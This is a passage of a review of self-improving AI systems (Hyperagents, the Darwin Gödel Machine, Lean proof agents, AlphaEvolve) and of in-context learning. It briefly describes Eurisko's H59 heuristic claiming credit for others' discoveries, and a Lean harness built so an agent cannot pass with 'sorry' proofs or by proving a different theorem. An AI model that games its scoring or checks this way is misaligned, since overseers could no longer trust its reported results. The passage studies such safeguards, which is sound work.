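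Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested this more directly. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, so here the link is direct descent. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both parts. In one version, the original meta agent made all the edits, so improvements to the meta agent had no effect. The researchers ran each method five times on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot.

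| Method | Paper review, median score | Robot rewards, median score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to the tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with the original meta agent. Their lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine hand-adapted to the tasks was not statistically significant, although five runs may be too few to detect a difference of this size. An editable meta level therefore beat a crude fixed one, but the experiment doesn't establish that it beats a carefully designed one.

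The zeros in the table also make the improvement look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

The strongest evidence comes from moving the meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers kept the meta agents fixed and gave each 50 rounds to improve a task agent. The median gain was zero with the original meta agent and 0.63 with meta agents that had evolved on the other two tasks. Almost all of the 0.63 gain remained when the researchers moved only the meta agent, without the evolved task agent. The evolved meta agents had added records of past scores and notes on why earlier changes had failed. According to one note, a version had overcorrected and started accepting 94% of papers.

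This head start made little difference when the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those that started with evolved meta agents reached 0.64, but the difference was not significant. On coding tasks, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had argued that editable meta levels matter most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

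*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a more cautious design in which one frozen model rewrites both its scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it, but can't change the outer code that runs this process. The scaffolds improved by up to 39 percentage points on several text-based games. They did not improve on NLE, a version of the game NetHack, which was too hard for the model.

### Learning inside a fixed network

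The hyperagents' notes help only because a model can use information in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained networks that could then learn new functions without further changes to their weights. One interpretation of in-context learning is that language models have acquired a learning algorithm of this kind.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model should predict y from x by multiplying x by some weight, and the weight starts at zero. After one step of gradient descent on a series of examples, the prediction for a new input q is

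prediction = η × [ y₁(x₁ · q) + y₂(x₂ · q) + … ]

where η is the step size. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which fits the pattern.

Attention, the central operation in a transformer, can compute the same sum. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by how well the inputs match. A network can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks with simplified attention, trained on problems like this one, behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts.

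This doesn't establish that large language models learn in the same way. They use a more complicated form of attention and are trained mostly on ordinary text. The examples in a prompt may serve only to identify a task the model already knows. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. A model that was learning the task from those labels should have done much worse. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the next year that larger models are better at following labels that contradict what they learned in training, so the explanation may depend on model size.

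Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, trace in-context learning to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, in which one network sets temporary weights for another. A simplified form of attention performs the same calculation. But language models acquired in-context learning while being trained to predict text, and nobody designed them to learn how to learn. Their link to the 1991 work is therefore a resemblance, even if similar mathematics describes both.

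### Reasoning about how long to reason

Russell and Wefald wanted a program to compute for longer only when the expected improvement in its decision was worth the delay. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, works similarly in ChatGPT. A router estimates how difficult a request is and sends it either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer before answering.

Extra reasoning can improve a system's performance substantially. When Yin and colleagues removed the tool that let Gödel Agent reason before acting, its score on MGSM fell from 64.2% to 50.8%. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the model reasons at length when it rewrites its scaffold but not when it plays the games. The experimenter set this in advance so that improvements in the games would come from the scaffold rather than from longer reasoning.

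Today's routers resemble Russell and Wefald's work on deciding how long to think. A router learns from experience which requests benefit from more reasoning, without calculating the value of each further step. This avoids the regress of deciding how long to spend on that decision, but the router can assign too little reasoning to a hard problem that looks easy. Ren and colleagues mention another forerunner, a 2015 design by Schmidhuber in which a controller learns to query a model of the world and use its answers in reasoning.

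### Proof of the output

Formal proof has survived mainly as a way to check a system's answers. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its prompts, tools and method of searching for proofs. The first agent made one attempt at each problem and could not repair a failed proof.

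The agent can't edit the code that runs Lean and awards the scores. This code checks each proof again, regardless of whether the agent reports success. It rejects proofs that contain "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. It also stops the agent from proving a different theorem from the one in the problem. Eurisko didn't protect its records this way, so H59 could get credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

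The difficulty of the problems rises with the agent's ability. The system replaces a problem only when every agent tested in that generation has solved it. The new problem comes from the next level of difficulty if the best agent solves at least 70% of the problems at the current level, and otherwise from the same level. Li and colleagues cite POET as an earlier system that developed tasks and solvers together. People still chose the pool of problems and sorted it into three levels.

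After 15 generations, the agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems not used in its development, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. The best agent from a run with a fixed set of problems solved 32.0%. There was only one run of each kind, and the researchers tested more agents from the first run than from the second. If all the agents within a run were equally good, picking the best from the larger group would account for about 3 points of the 13-point difference between the two results.

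In a Gödel machine, the proof is about the rewrite. In this system, Lean proves that an answer is correct, while a test score determines how likely a rewritten agent is to produce descendants. The Lean proof doesn't show whether the rewrite will help with the next problem. The system's self-modification descends from the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, but its use of proof only resembles the original Gödel machine's.

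When AlphaEvolve sped up part of a transformer's attention calculation by 32%, the check on the new code came closer to a proof. The system first compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Their confirmation corresponds to the first step of Schmidhuber's proof about a faster subroutine, but they didn't have to prove anything about the effect on later rewrites.

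### What did not survive

Lenat wrote AM's 115 starting concepts by hand and spent years finding a language in which small edits to heuristics made sense. Language models pick up concepts from text, and they can make sensible edits in ordinary programming languages. Ren and colleagues argue that this leaves a system with far fewer changes to consider than earlier systems had, since those had to search through low-level code or raw network weights. Designers still write prompts and tools by hand, but they no longer have to define every concept an agent uses.

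Current systems also lack the Gödel machine's complete axioms describing the machine and its world. For an agent built around a language model, such axioms would have to support proofs about how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new prompt. Current systems use proof where the requirement is narrow and exact, as in a Lean theorem, and tests for the rest.

None of these systems rewrites all of itself. Gödel Agent can replace its own code but not the weights of the model that writes the replacements. In the main experiments with hyperagents, the model, the scoring and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. Keeping them fixed makes experiments safer and easier to compare, but it also prevents a system from improving the scoring or the choice of parents when either is poor.

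Most systems leave the model frozen because changing the scaffold is faster than changing the weights and easier to undo. Ren and colleagues also describe systems that train their models on data or experience they generate themselves. This training is slower but can improve performance on many tasks at once. A frozen model limits what a better scaffold can achieve, as the failure on NLE shows.

Good expected machines to speed up the design of better machines, and AlphaEvolve is a small example. It made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which reduced the total training time by 1%. Gemini is also the model inside AlphaEvolve, so the system helped to train its own successors. Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker, which a single saving of 1% can't show. Zhang and colleagues say that their results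 with hyperagents don't yet establish improvement that accelerates itself. A direct test would measure whether equally large improvements take less and less time as AI does more of the work.
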